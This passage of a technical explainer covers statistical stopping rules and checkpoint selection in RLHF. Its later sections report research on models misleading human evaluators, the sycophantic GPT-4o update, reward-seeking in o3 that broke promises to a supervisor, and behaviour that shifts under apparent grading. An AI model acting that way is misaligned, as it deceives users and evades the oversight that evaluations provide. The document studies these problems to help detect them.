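or 2.9 percentage points. Two equally good checkpoints, scored on separate samples of 300 prompts, would differ by more than 3 points almost half the time.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the true win rate falls by 3 points between two checkpoints. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each checkpoint gets its own random sample of prompts, each sample needs

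$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.25}{0.03^2}\approx 4{,}400$$

prompts. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A 1-point fall would take nine times as many.

Using the same prompts for both checkpoints reduces the number of prompts needed. A sample with many easy prompts raises both scores, so the effect cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If 20% of prompts switch between a win and a loss, the variance of the difference is about 0.20 per prompt instead of 0.50, and the developer needs about 1,700 prompts.

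For example, suppose that 36 of 300 prompts change from wins to losses and 24 change from losses to wins. The win rate has fallen by 4 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{60}/300$, or 2.6 points. McNemar's test uses only the 60 changed verdicts. A fair coin would split them at least this unevenly about 15% of the time, so the fall could easily be chance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested its formula for the number of prompts needed on three pairs of models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points. With the number prescribed for 80% power, McNemar's test detected the difference in 80–83% of repeated samples.

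Some of the remaining noise comes from the policy giving different responses to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from the noise due to the choice of questions and finds that prediction noise is typically larger in paired comparisons. Averaging several responses per prompt reduces it. If prediction noise accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 in the example, four responses per prompt lower the variance to 0.05 + 0.15/4, or about 0.09, and 760 prompts are enough. But each checkpoint must then generate about 3,000 responses instead of 1,700, so this helps only when good prompts are scarcer than computation.

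Four responses to one prompt are not independent, so the developer should average them before computing a standard error, or resample whole prompts, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrases of the same question. That paper cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, a standard error of 2.9 points would be reported as 1.2 to 1.7.

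Differences between models are often within the noise too. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run will usually be even closer in quality.

A developer can also score prompts in batches until the estimate is precise enough. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews rules of this kind, which fix the acceptable error in advance and let the data determine the sample size. For a margin of error of 3 points at 95% confidence, a win rate near 50% takes about 1,070 prompts and one near 80% takes about 680. Adding prompts until a fall becomes significant, however, raises the false alarm rate. If two checkpoints are equally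 good, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14% of the time.

### Declines, patience and change-point tests

The developer also needs a rule for reading the whole curve. The simplest one stops after $k$ consecutive declines, much like Prechelt's UP criteria. Its false-alarm rate on a flat curve is easy to derive if the noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next. A sequence of $k$ declines involves $k+1$ scores. All $(k+1)!$ orders of those scores are equally likely, and in only one of them does every score fall below the last. The probability is therefore

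$$\frac{1}{(k+1)!},$$

which is 1 in 6 for $k=2$. A run gives the rule many chances to fire, so the probability of a false alarm somewhere in the run is much higher.

| Consecutive declines required | Chance at a given point | Chance somewhere in ten flat checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 1 in 6 | 77% |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 23% |
| 4 | 1 in 120 | 4% |

This argument fails if noise carries over from each checkpoint to the next. In the extreme case, where each score equals the last one plus a random step, two declines in a row have a probability of 1 in 4. Scoring every checkpoint on the same prompts doesn't invalidate the argument, because luck that raises all the scores equally doesn't change their order.

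A false alarm on a truly flat curve loses no quality, because all the checkpoints are equally good. It does harm when the policy is still improving slowly. If quality rises by a quarter of a standard error per checkpoint, the chance of two declines at a given point is still about 10%. The rule is also slow to detect real damage. When quality falls by a full standard error per checkpoint, two successive steps both show a decline only about 54% of the time.

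A patience rule counts checkpoints since the best score, so a small recovery doesn't reset the count. If the win rate peaks at 60% and the next four scores are 57%, 58%, 55% and 56%, a patience of four ends the run at the last of them, even though the win rate never fell twice in a row. Patience also stops runs that have merely levelled off. On a flat curve, the first of four scores is the highest with probability 1 in 4, so a patience of three stops the run at its first opportunity six times as often as a rule that requires three declines in a row. Stopping a flat run is reasonable if further training would only give the policy more time to find exploits. However, one lucky score early in the run can be too high for later, better checkpoints to beat.

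Neither rule uses the size of a fall. Change-point tests do. One of them, CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls from a reference level $m$, after subtracting an allowance $a$ for noise:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+m-x_t-a),$$

where $x_t$ is the score at checkpoint $t$. It gives an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold. With a reference of 60, an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 5, the scores 57, 58 and 55 bring the total to 1.5, 2.0 and 5.5, so the alarm comes at the third score after the peak.

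CUSUM works best when the normal level is known, as it might be for a factory machine. A policy in training has no known normal level, and its highest score so far is likely to be inflated by noise. If the true level at the peak was 58, the total computed from that level would have been only 2.0 after all four later scores, too low to raise an alarm.

### A simulated test of two declines

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the rule of two consecutive declines as part of a scheduler for shared computing clusters. The scheduler compares each held-out score from a run with the previous one and counts consecutive declines, resetting the count to zero when the score rises or stays the same. When the count reaches two, the scheduler ends the run, frees its processors and keeps the best checkpoint.

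The test took place in a simulator, with no actual training. In the main experiment, 80% of the 200 jobs were reinforcement learning runs. In 60% of those runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. The rest were healthy, and their underlying scores rose until the end. The scheduler received a noisy score after every 15% of a run, but no information about which kind of run it was.

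| Rule | Stops that were correct | Over-optimising runs stopped | Reported false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Stop every run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The fixed stopping time saved more computing time than stopping after two declines, but it also ended every healthy run. The denominator in the last column evidently includes the other fine-tuning jobs in the simulator, although Zhang and colleagues describe the column as a rate among healthy reinforcement learning runs. If their description were right, the fixed-time rule would have a rate of 100%. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, the rate for stopping after two declines is about 1.5/64.5, or 2.3%.

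That is still far below the 77% calculated for ten flat checkpoints, mainly because every healthy run in the simulator keeps improving. A real run that levels off would cause many more alarms. The simulated falls were also large, 0.10 to 0.30 from the peak, whereas panel reward fell by less than 0.02 in both weak-grader runs by Mahmoud and colleagues.

The stopping rule performed worse as the noise increased. With a standard deviation of 0.03 per score, about what 300 win-or-loss verdicts would give, 96.6% of stops were correct. At 0.12, 81.1% were correct, and the rule missed 30% of the over-optimising runs. The simulated noise was independent between checkpoints, and Zhang and colleagues expect that correlated noise would produce more false positives. They say the main evidence still missing is a test on real training curves.

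The best value of $k$ depends on how often the developer evaluates the policy. In the simulator, a rule that stopped the run after four declines almost never took effect, because there were too few scores between the peak and the end of the run. Scoring every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation, compared with 10% at the default interval. But closer checkpoints differ less in quality, and the paper doesn't report false-positive rates for this experiment.

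### A minimum win rate

A developer can also require each stage of training to beat the previous one by a set margin. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, whose method alternates between training a policy and updating its reward model. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and compared its responses with those of the policy from the start of the stage, on a fixed set of 2,000 prompts. They kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate unless that rate was below 60%, in which case they ended training and returned to the previous stage's policy.

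To test the threshold, they split the training prompts into four stages. GPT-4 judged each stage's policy on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, with an adjustment for response length.

| Stage | Win rate over the previous policy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The threshold rejected the fourth stage, the only one in which the AlpacaEval score fell. The policy got worse despite a 57.7% win rate, and sampling noise does not explain the mismatch. With 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.1 points, so 57.7% is nearly seven standard errors above 50%. A rule that continued after any statistically significant win would have kept the fourth policy.

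The judge is probably the reason. Shi and colleagues counted wins with the same reward model that had ranked the training responses for that stage, so the win rates include any exploits the policy had learned. The 60% threshold leaves a margin for this error, but they chose it after seeing the 63.5% from the first stage, and it prevented only one bad update in one experiment. A different grader might need a larger margin, because its win rate could still be 65% while the policy gets worse. With an independent held-out grader, the margin could be smaller, and a test for noise would be more meaningful.

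### The winning score is too high

A stopping rule usually returns the checkpoint with the best score, and that score tends to overstate the checkpoint's quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the highest score will be 1.9 standard errors above the true value. With 300 prompts per checkpoint and a win rate near 50%, that is 5.4 percentage points, so a developer could report a win rate of 55% for a policy that is no better than its starting point.

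Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces the bias, because only the differences between checkpoints affect the choice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the bias falls to $1.9\times2.9\times\sqrt{1-0.6}$, or about 3.4 points.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general limit on this kind of bias. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of each score and $I$ the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the scores. Mutual information measures how much the choice depends on the noise. For normally distributed errors, the average bias is at most

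$$\sigma\sqrt{2I}.$$

When a developer picks the highest of $m$ scores, $I$ can't exceed $\log m$. For 20 checkpoints, this limits the bias to 2.4 standard errors, somewhat above the actual 1.9. If one checkpoint is so much better that it would score highest on almost any sample of prompts, the choice hardly depends on noise, and both $I$ and the bias are close to zero. If the developer chooses on one set of prompts and measures on another, $I$ is exactly zero.

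A fresh test set removes the selection bias. The developer should use it only to test the chosen checkpoint, since choosing again after seeing the test scores would bring the bias back. Even with selection bias, the highest-scoring checkpoint may still be the best guess, but the score used to select it is a bad estimate of how good it is.

### Reusing the same prompts in later runs

Developers usually train more than once. If they carry out 50 runs with 20 checkpoints each and report the best of the 1,000 scores, the limit grows only to 3.7 standard errors, provided that earlier scores did not influence later runs. In practice, a developer may change the rubric after one disappointing curve and the learning rate after another. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call such reuse of held-out data adaptive and list checking a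 stopping condition among its common forms.

They showed how much this can inflate a held-out score in an experiment on data with no signal. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, and every example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The procedure kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into one classifier. Because this added together many small chance correlations, the classifier's held-out accuracy was over 63%. The standard error was 0.5 points, so the accuracy was about 26 standard errors too high, compared with fewer than 4 for the best of 10,000 fixed classifiers.

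Something similar can happen when a developer keeps every change to the training method that raises the score on the same 300 prompts. Luck in the sampled responses doesn't carry over, because each new policy generates new ones. But a change may help more on those 300 prompts than on others, and the effects of several such changes can add up. Russo and Zou note that the error can grow in proportion to $\sqrt k$ after $k$ adaptive measurements. In their model, adding suitable noise to each reported result slows the growth to $k^{1/4}$.

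Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out set. When training a policy, the developer could keep a working set of prompts for everyday use and a guarded set that only the algorithm can read. For each checkpoint, the algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the working set's score, so the developer learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more, it returns the guarded set's score with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget reaches zero.

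In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported accuracies close to the true 50%. Its formal guarantee requires far more data than developers have. With the constants in the theorem, a developer who wants 1,000 answers to be correct within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten disagreements, would need about 70 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use, and they chose looser settings for the experiment.

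Their other algorithm, SparseValidate, suits a stopping rule better because it returns only yes or no. After each run, a developer might ask whether the chosen checkpoint does worse than the starting policy on the guarded prompts by more than a set margin. Suppose the chance of a false "yes" is 0.1% for any policy that is really no worse. If the developer asks up to 20 such questions and retires the set after the first "yes", there are at most 21 possible histories of answers before the last question. The chance of a false "yes" to that question is then at most 21 × 0.1%, or 2.1%, even if earlier answers influenced the policy.

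When there are plenty of suitable prompts, replacing them is simpler than using either algorithm. Restricting access is more useful for prompts that are expensive to produce, such as medical questions with answers checked by specialists.

### A complete rule, applied to ten checkpoints

The following rule combines these ideas. It is an illustration, and a developer would have to adjust its numbers to the grader, the budget and the smallest decline that matters. Before training, the developer sets aside 1,000 working prompts, 2,000 reserve prompts and 1,000 test prompts, and writes down six steps:

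1. Every 100 steps, have the held-out grader compare the policy with its starting point on the working prompts. End the run at step 1,500 or at the KL limit, whichever comes first.
2. Pause if the current win rate is more than two standard errors below the best so far, using the standard error of the paired difference.
3. During the pause, compare those two checkpoints on the reserve prompts. If the earlier one is better by more than two standard errors, stop. Otherwise continue, and use new reserve prompts for the next pause.
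4. Stop if five checkpoints pass without a new best score.
5. Keep the earliest checkpoint within one standard error of the best.
6. Compare that checkpoint with the starting policy on the test prompts, and report only this result.

In a hypothetical run, about 200 of the 1,000 verdicts differ between any two checkpoints. The standard error of a difference is then $\sqrt{200}/1{,}000$, or 1.4 points, so under the rule training pauses after a fall of more than 2.8 points.

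| Step | Win rate | Consecutive declines | Checkpoints since the best | Points below the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 58.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 57.9% | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 57.6% | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 60.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 600 | 62.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 700 | 63.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 | 62.7% | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 900 | 60.9% | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 59.2% | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |

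Stopping after two consecutive declines would have ended this run at step 400 and kept the checkpoint from step 200, although the score had fallen by only half a standard error in total. The six-step rule does not pause the run until step 1,000, when the score is three standard errors below its best.

On the reserve prompts, the checkpoint from step 700 wins 62.4% of comparisons and the one from step 1,000 wins 58.7%. The gap has shrunk from 4.2 to 3.7 points, as expected if the best score was partly lucky. But with 2,000 prompts the standard error is only 1.0 point, so the decline is real as far as the held-out grader can measure, and training stops.

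The developer then keeps the checkpoint from step 600, because its 62.3% is within 1.4 points of the highest score. The working prompts don't provide enough evidence to distinguish it reliably from step 700, and a policy trained for fewer steps has had fewer chances to learn exploits that the held-out grader also misses. The same preference would favor step 250 over step 350, which nearly tie in the weak-grader medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues.

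On the test prompts, the chosen checkpoint wins 61.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The developer reports that figure instead of the 63.4% at the top of the curve. Human raters should also judge a sample of the test responses, because the figure still depends on the held-out grader.

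## When the policy sways or recognises the evaluation

Human raters can correct a held-out grader only if they can tell good responses from merely convincing ones. Training can make that harder, even when the raters' verdicts never enter the reward. A policy may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, which makes its test scores a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. Evaluating on more prompts doesn't fix either problem, because they don't come from sampling noise or from reusing the same held-out set.

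### Answers that convince without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two policies, each with seven billion parameters, on tasks with known answers. One policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

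The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two models. The programming run had no learned grader. Its reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, to imitate people who check a program with a few easy inputs.

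Wen and colleagues then hired 35 evaluators for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the programs. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training. They had three minutes per question or ten per program, and the students could write and run their own tests.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | Mistaken verdicts, before training | Mistaken verdicts, after training |
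|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three runs, while correctness barely changed. The programmers who evaluated the code spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and the later programs were also harder to read. In question-answering, the later arguments were more consistent and used more believable invented evidence.

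Suppose a policy answers half its questions correctly throughout training, and raters always accept 80% of the correct answers. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers at the start, overall approval is 60%. If they later accept 65% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 72.5%, and a rule that keeps the checkpoint with the highest approval picks the later one, although it is no more accurate. At that point, even a policy that got every question wrong would have 65% approval, higher than the 60% at the start of training.

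### Flaws in the experiment

The question-answering results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the passage, so neither could check an answer against it. The policy received only a short excerpt from the passage's opening, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these excerpts lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the experiment, the trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

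They then repeated the run with the general reward model, using a newer policy, the full passage and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they kept the newer set-up but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the passage made a large difference, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the policy's access from the effect of the reward model's.

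The rerun covered one of the three settings and included no human evaluators. It shows that training can improve accuracy when the grader and the policy have the facts, but not that people would catch the remaining errors. A policy could answer more questions correctly and still argue better for its wrong answers.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original team, Wen and colleagues. They defend the design by saying that truncation is common where computing is limited, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to read it. On that defence, the finding applies to graders that can't check what they score, which is still a useful warning but narrower than the original paper's claim about standard training.

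The programming result is more robust. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that run came from automatic tests, so the direct evidence that optimising against a *learned* grader makes people worse evaluators comes from the disputed half of the study.

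### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that preceded the release.

Offline evaluations generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old model. Some expert testers, who talked to the model informally, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

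The A/B tests were less independent of the training reward than they seemed. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests counted the same kind of rating, so users' taste for agreeable answers could influence both. OpenAI believes the new reward helped weaken the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy, but the company changed several things at once and calls this an early assessment.

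In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's first statement, which says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may rate the answer highly and regret it a month later.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, personality and other behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for informal checks and an optional trial phase for volunteers. There are no results to show how well these commitments work. The incident also can't show how often expert testers object to models that turn out to be fine.

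When a tester objects to a checkpoint, the developer can try to measure the problem. If the tester finds the responses too agreeable, for example, the developer can write 200 prompts in which the user is plainly mistaken and count how often each checkpoint agrees.

### Behaviour that depends on the apparent grader

If a policy has learned to respond to signs of grading, raters may judge its test responses perfectly and still learn little about its ordinary ones. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, give an example from a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. In its written reasoning, the model put the grader ahead of the user's request.

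Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI use the term "reward-seeking" for when a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information the model uses as if it were true. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test.

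Højmark and colleagues instead change the belief by fine-tuning on invented documents, such as news articles and manuals. They make two copies of a model. For one copy, the documents say that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. For the other, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the share of programs with single quotation marks, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader: single, users: double})-R(\text{grader: double, users: single}).$$

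If the two shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. The opposing preference is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. For most comparisons, the researchers convert the shares to log-odds, which can still show a change when a share is close to 0% or 100%.

They tested the method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every test, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of the four test sets. They then applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the gap on one feature of coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points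 in Kimi K2.5.

The next test used four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so a general increase in sensitivity to the documents doesn't easily explain the result.

### A ranking of checkpoints that reverses

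Another result from the same method is directly relevant to choosing a checkpoint. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task completed, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises kept when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Promises kept when the grader supposedly rewards completion |
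|---|---|---|
| Early | 76% | 60% |
| Late | 91% | 13% |

A developer who tested honesty under the first belief would find the late checkpoint 15 points better, but one who tested it under the second would find the early checkpoint 47 points better. Each figure comes from about 300 responses, so chance doesn't explain either difference. Before any of these documents were introduced, the late checkpoint scored close to the 13% figure, so its good score depended on the belief that honesty would be rewarded.

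A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also had a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint. The evidence still comes from one training run, and the documents described automatic code graders. A commenter on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum post about the work, doubts that invented documents will keep working on models better at noticing false information.

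Reading the policy's reasoning takes less work but misses cases. In tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39–42%. OpenAI reports that reasoning about grading and oversight grew during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, even in games. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

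### Worse behaviour under apparent grading

An evaluation that looks graded can also make a policy look worse than it is in ordinary use. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a study, published in August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find, including tasks whose automatic grading invited cheating. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. It behaved worse when the setting presented an ethical question as a graded task. The post gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

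A policy can therefore behave better or worse in graded settings than in ordinary ones, depending on what it has learned that graders reward. If tests make a late checkpoint look too good, the developer trains for too long. If they make it look too bad, the developer may discard a checkpoint that would have served users well, although it would still be risky wherever real work resembles a test.

It is unclear how much of this applies to learned graders. The o3 measurements concern beliefs about automatic graders, and according to the blog, so do the flawed environments. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an experiment that added a vector to the hidden states of Qwen3.6-27B. The vector came from the difference between prompts that announced automated grading and prompts that announced a human evaluator. Adding it changed the model's results on tests for falsehood,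 violence and reward hacking. The researchers say they are unsure how to interpret this.

According to the blog's summary, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that models learn to hack automatic graders but can only flatter or game rubric judges, and that they treat people more like rubric judges than automatic graders. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argues in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that models carry habits from training into ordinary use, rather than a pursuit of reward. A commenter replies that growing evidence from several models contradicts this. If Nostalgebraist is right, a learned-grader exploit such as a needless closing assurance will also appear in ordinary use, where a developer can see it without a hidden test, though deliberate cheating would be harder to observe.

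### Checks to add to a stopping rule

To look for dependence on apparent grading, a developer can write each held-out prompt in two versions. One mentions points, a rubric or tests, and the other reads like an ordinary request. Raters then judge the responses without seeing which version produced them. Here are invented acceptance rates for 500 prompts:

| Version of the prompt | Step 200 | Step 600 | Change |
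|---|---|---|---|
| Looks graded | 62% | 72% | +10 points |
| Looks ordinary | 61% | 60% | −1 point |

The two changes differ by 11 points. If all the verdicts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.5 points, so this is reasonably strong evidence of a growing gap. The developer should then choose the checkpoint by its results on ordinary-looking prompts and find out how the graded prompts differ. A constant gap matters less because it doesn't change how the checkpoints rank.

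Finding no gap is weaker evidence than finding one, since the policy may recognise both versions as tests. Using prompts from real users, with their consent, reduces this risk. In January 2026, Anthropic added measures to Petri 2.0, a tool for automated audits, to make test scenarios more realistic. In a separate audit, Anthropic chose its main cases from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, but warned that this was far from enough.

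For each remedy, the table lists the closest test in the work described above. None of these tests used the remedy to choose a checkpoint.

| Remedy | Closest test | Type of training grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified answers | Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward | Answer key or full program tests | Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled people far less often |
| Tools for evaluators | Programmers could run their own tests | Two automatic tests | They still accepted more wrong programs after training; no group worked without tools |
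| More time for evaluators | None; Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed | – | Unknown |
| Source material | Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to the policy and the reward model | Learned | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; no people took part |
| Changing the apparent grader | Højmark and colleagues compared opposite beliefs | Mostly automatic | The method identified most known targets |
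| Delayed outcomes | None; OpenAI blamed short-term feedback after the fact | Several signals, including user ratings | Unknown |

Verified answers have the best support, and they can also show whether raters are becoming worse at judging responses. The developer mixes questions with known answers into the human comparisons and records the share of wrong responses that raters accept at each checkpoint. If that share rises, a rising approval rate is no longer a reason to continue training. The developer should then give raters the source material and more time, and measure the share again to see whether this helps.

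Delayed outcomes, such as whether a user's program still works a week later, arrive too late to guide most runs. They are more useful for checking the held-out signal between runs. If users preferred one released model at first but had worse results with it later, the developer knows not to choose the next checkpoint by immediate ratings. The test with invented documents also takes a lot of compute, since it needs two fine-tuned copies per comparison. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recommends auditing checkpoints during training instead of waiting for deployment. A developer could limit the audit to the checkpoint the stopping rule selected and one from early in the run.

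## What to do after stopping

The checkpoint that a stopping rule picks may still fall short of what the developer wanted. More training against the same grader is unlikely to help once its score has stopped tracking quality. The developer can keep the checkpoint, retrain the grader on new labels, restart the policy, or change the objective. The outside comparisons that ended the run can also help the developer choose among these options.

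| Finding | Next step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint beats the starting policy by enough for its intended use | Keep it | Another round costs labels and computation and may add little |
| People reject responses that the grader favours, and its labels hardly covered such responses | Label the policy's current responses and retrain the grader | The new labels cover the responses that the grader gets wrong |
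| Nearly every response contains the same exploit | Retrain the grader, then restart from the original policy | The trained policy seldom produces an alternative to reinforce |
| Judges who haven't seen the criteria prefer the starting policy to every checkpoint | Change the criteria or the labellers' instructions | A more accurate grader would apply the same faulty criteria |

Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader points towards the last row. The grader applied its rubric well, but the final policy still lost to the untrained model when judges did not use the rubric.

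### The predicted gain from refreshed graders

Gao and colleagues used their single-run formula to estimate what a series of new graders could add. Suppose the policy travels a total distance $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. They assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that the distances add up. The total gain is then

$$k\cdot\frac dk\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k .$$

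The extra gain over a single run is therefore $\beta d\log k$. With $\beta=0.5$, $d=2.72$ and $k=4$, it is 1.9 standard deviations of the gold score. If $\alpha=1$, this adds to the 1.36 standard deviations that a single run gains at its peak.

Training new graders helps because the model never moves far from the responses that the current grader learned from. It doesn't recover the quality lost to random error, which Gao and colleagues link to $\alpha$, because each new grader makes random errors too.

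In the example, each round moves the policy 0.46 nats from where that round began. Divergence is the square of distance, and the distances add across rounds, so the four rounds together move the policy 7.4 nats from the original. Adding the four divergences would give only 1.8 nats.

The prediction is probably optimistic. For a fixed total distance, the gain grows without limit under the formula as the rounds get shorter, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance and leave both assumptions for others to test. The alternative formula with a finite initial slope would cap the total gain at $\alpha d$ for any number of rounds, but it extrapolated worse in their experiments.

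### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such rounds with simulated labels in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold grader chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated this four times, with eight random seeds for most configurations, and varied three parts of the procedure.

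| What they varied | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the reward model | The latest round's; all rounds' together; a sample from every round, with the total fixed | All rounds together did best, but every option beat a single round |
| Reward for the policy | The newest model's score; the average or lowest score from all models so far; the score of one model with averaged weights | Little difference between the newest, the average and the averaged weights |
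| Where the policy started | The original policy; the previous round's policy; a point between two earlier sets of weights | The original policy was the most robust start |

Over-optimisation became milder with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. In the fourth, policies restarted from the original policy kept positive gold scores even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method.

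Part of the benefit came from having more data, since by the fourth round the combined dataset was four times the size of the first. However, a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first one, so labels on current responses help even when their number stays the same. Wolf and colleagues didn't compare the combined dataset with 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses, which would have shown how much of the improvement a developer could get without waiting for a new policy.

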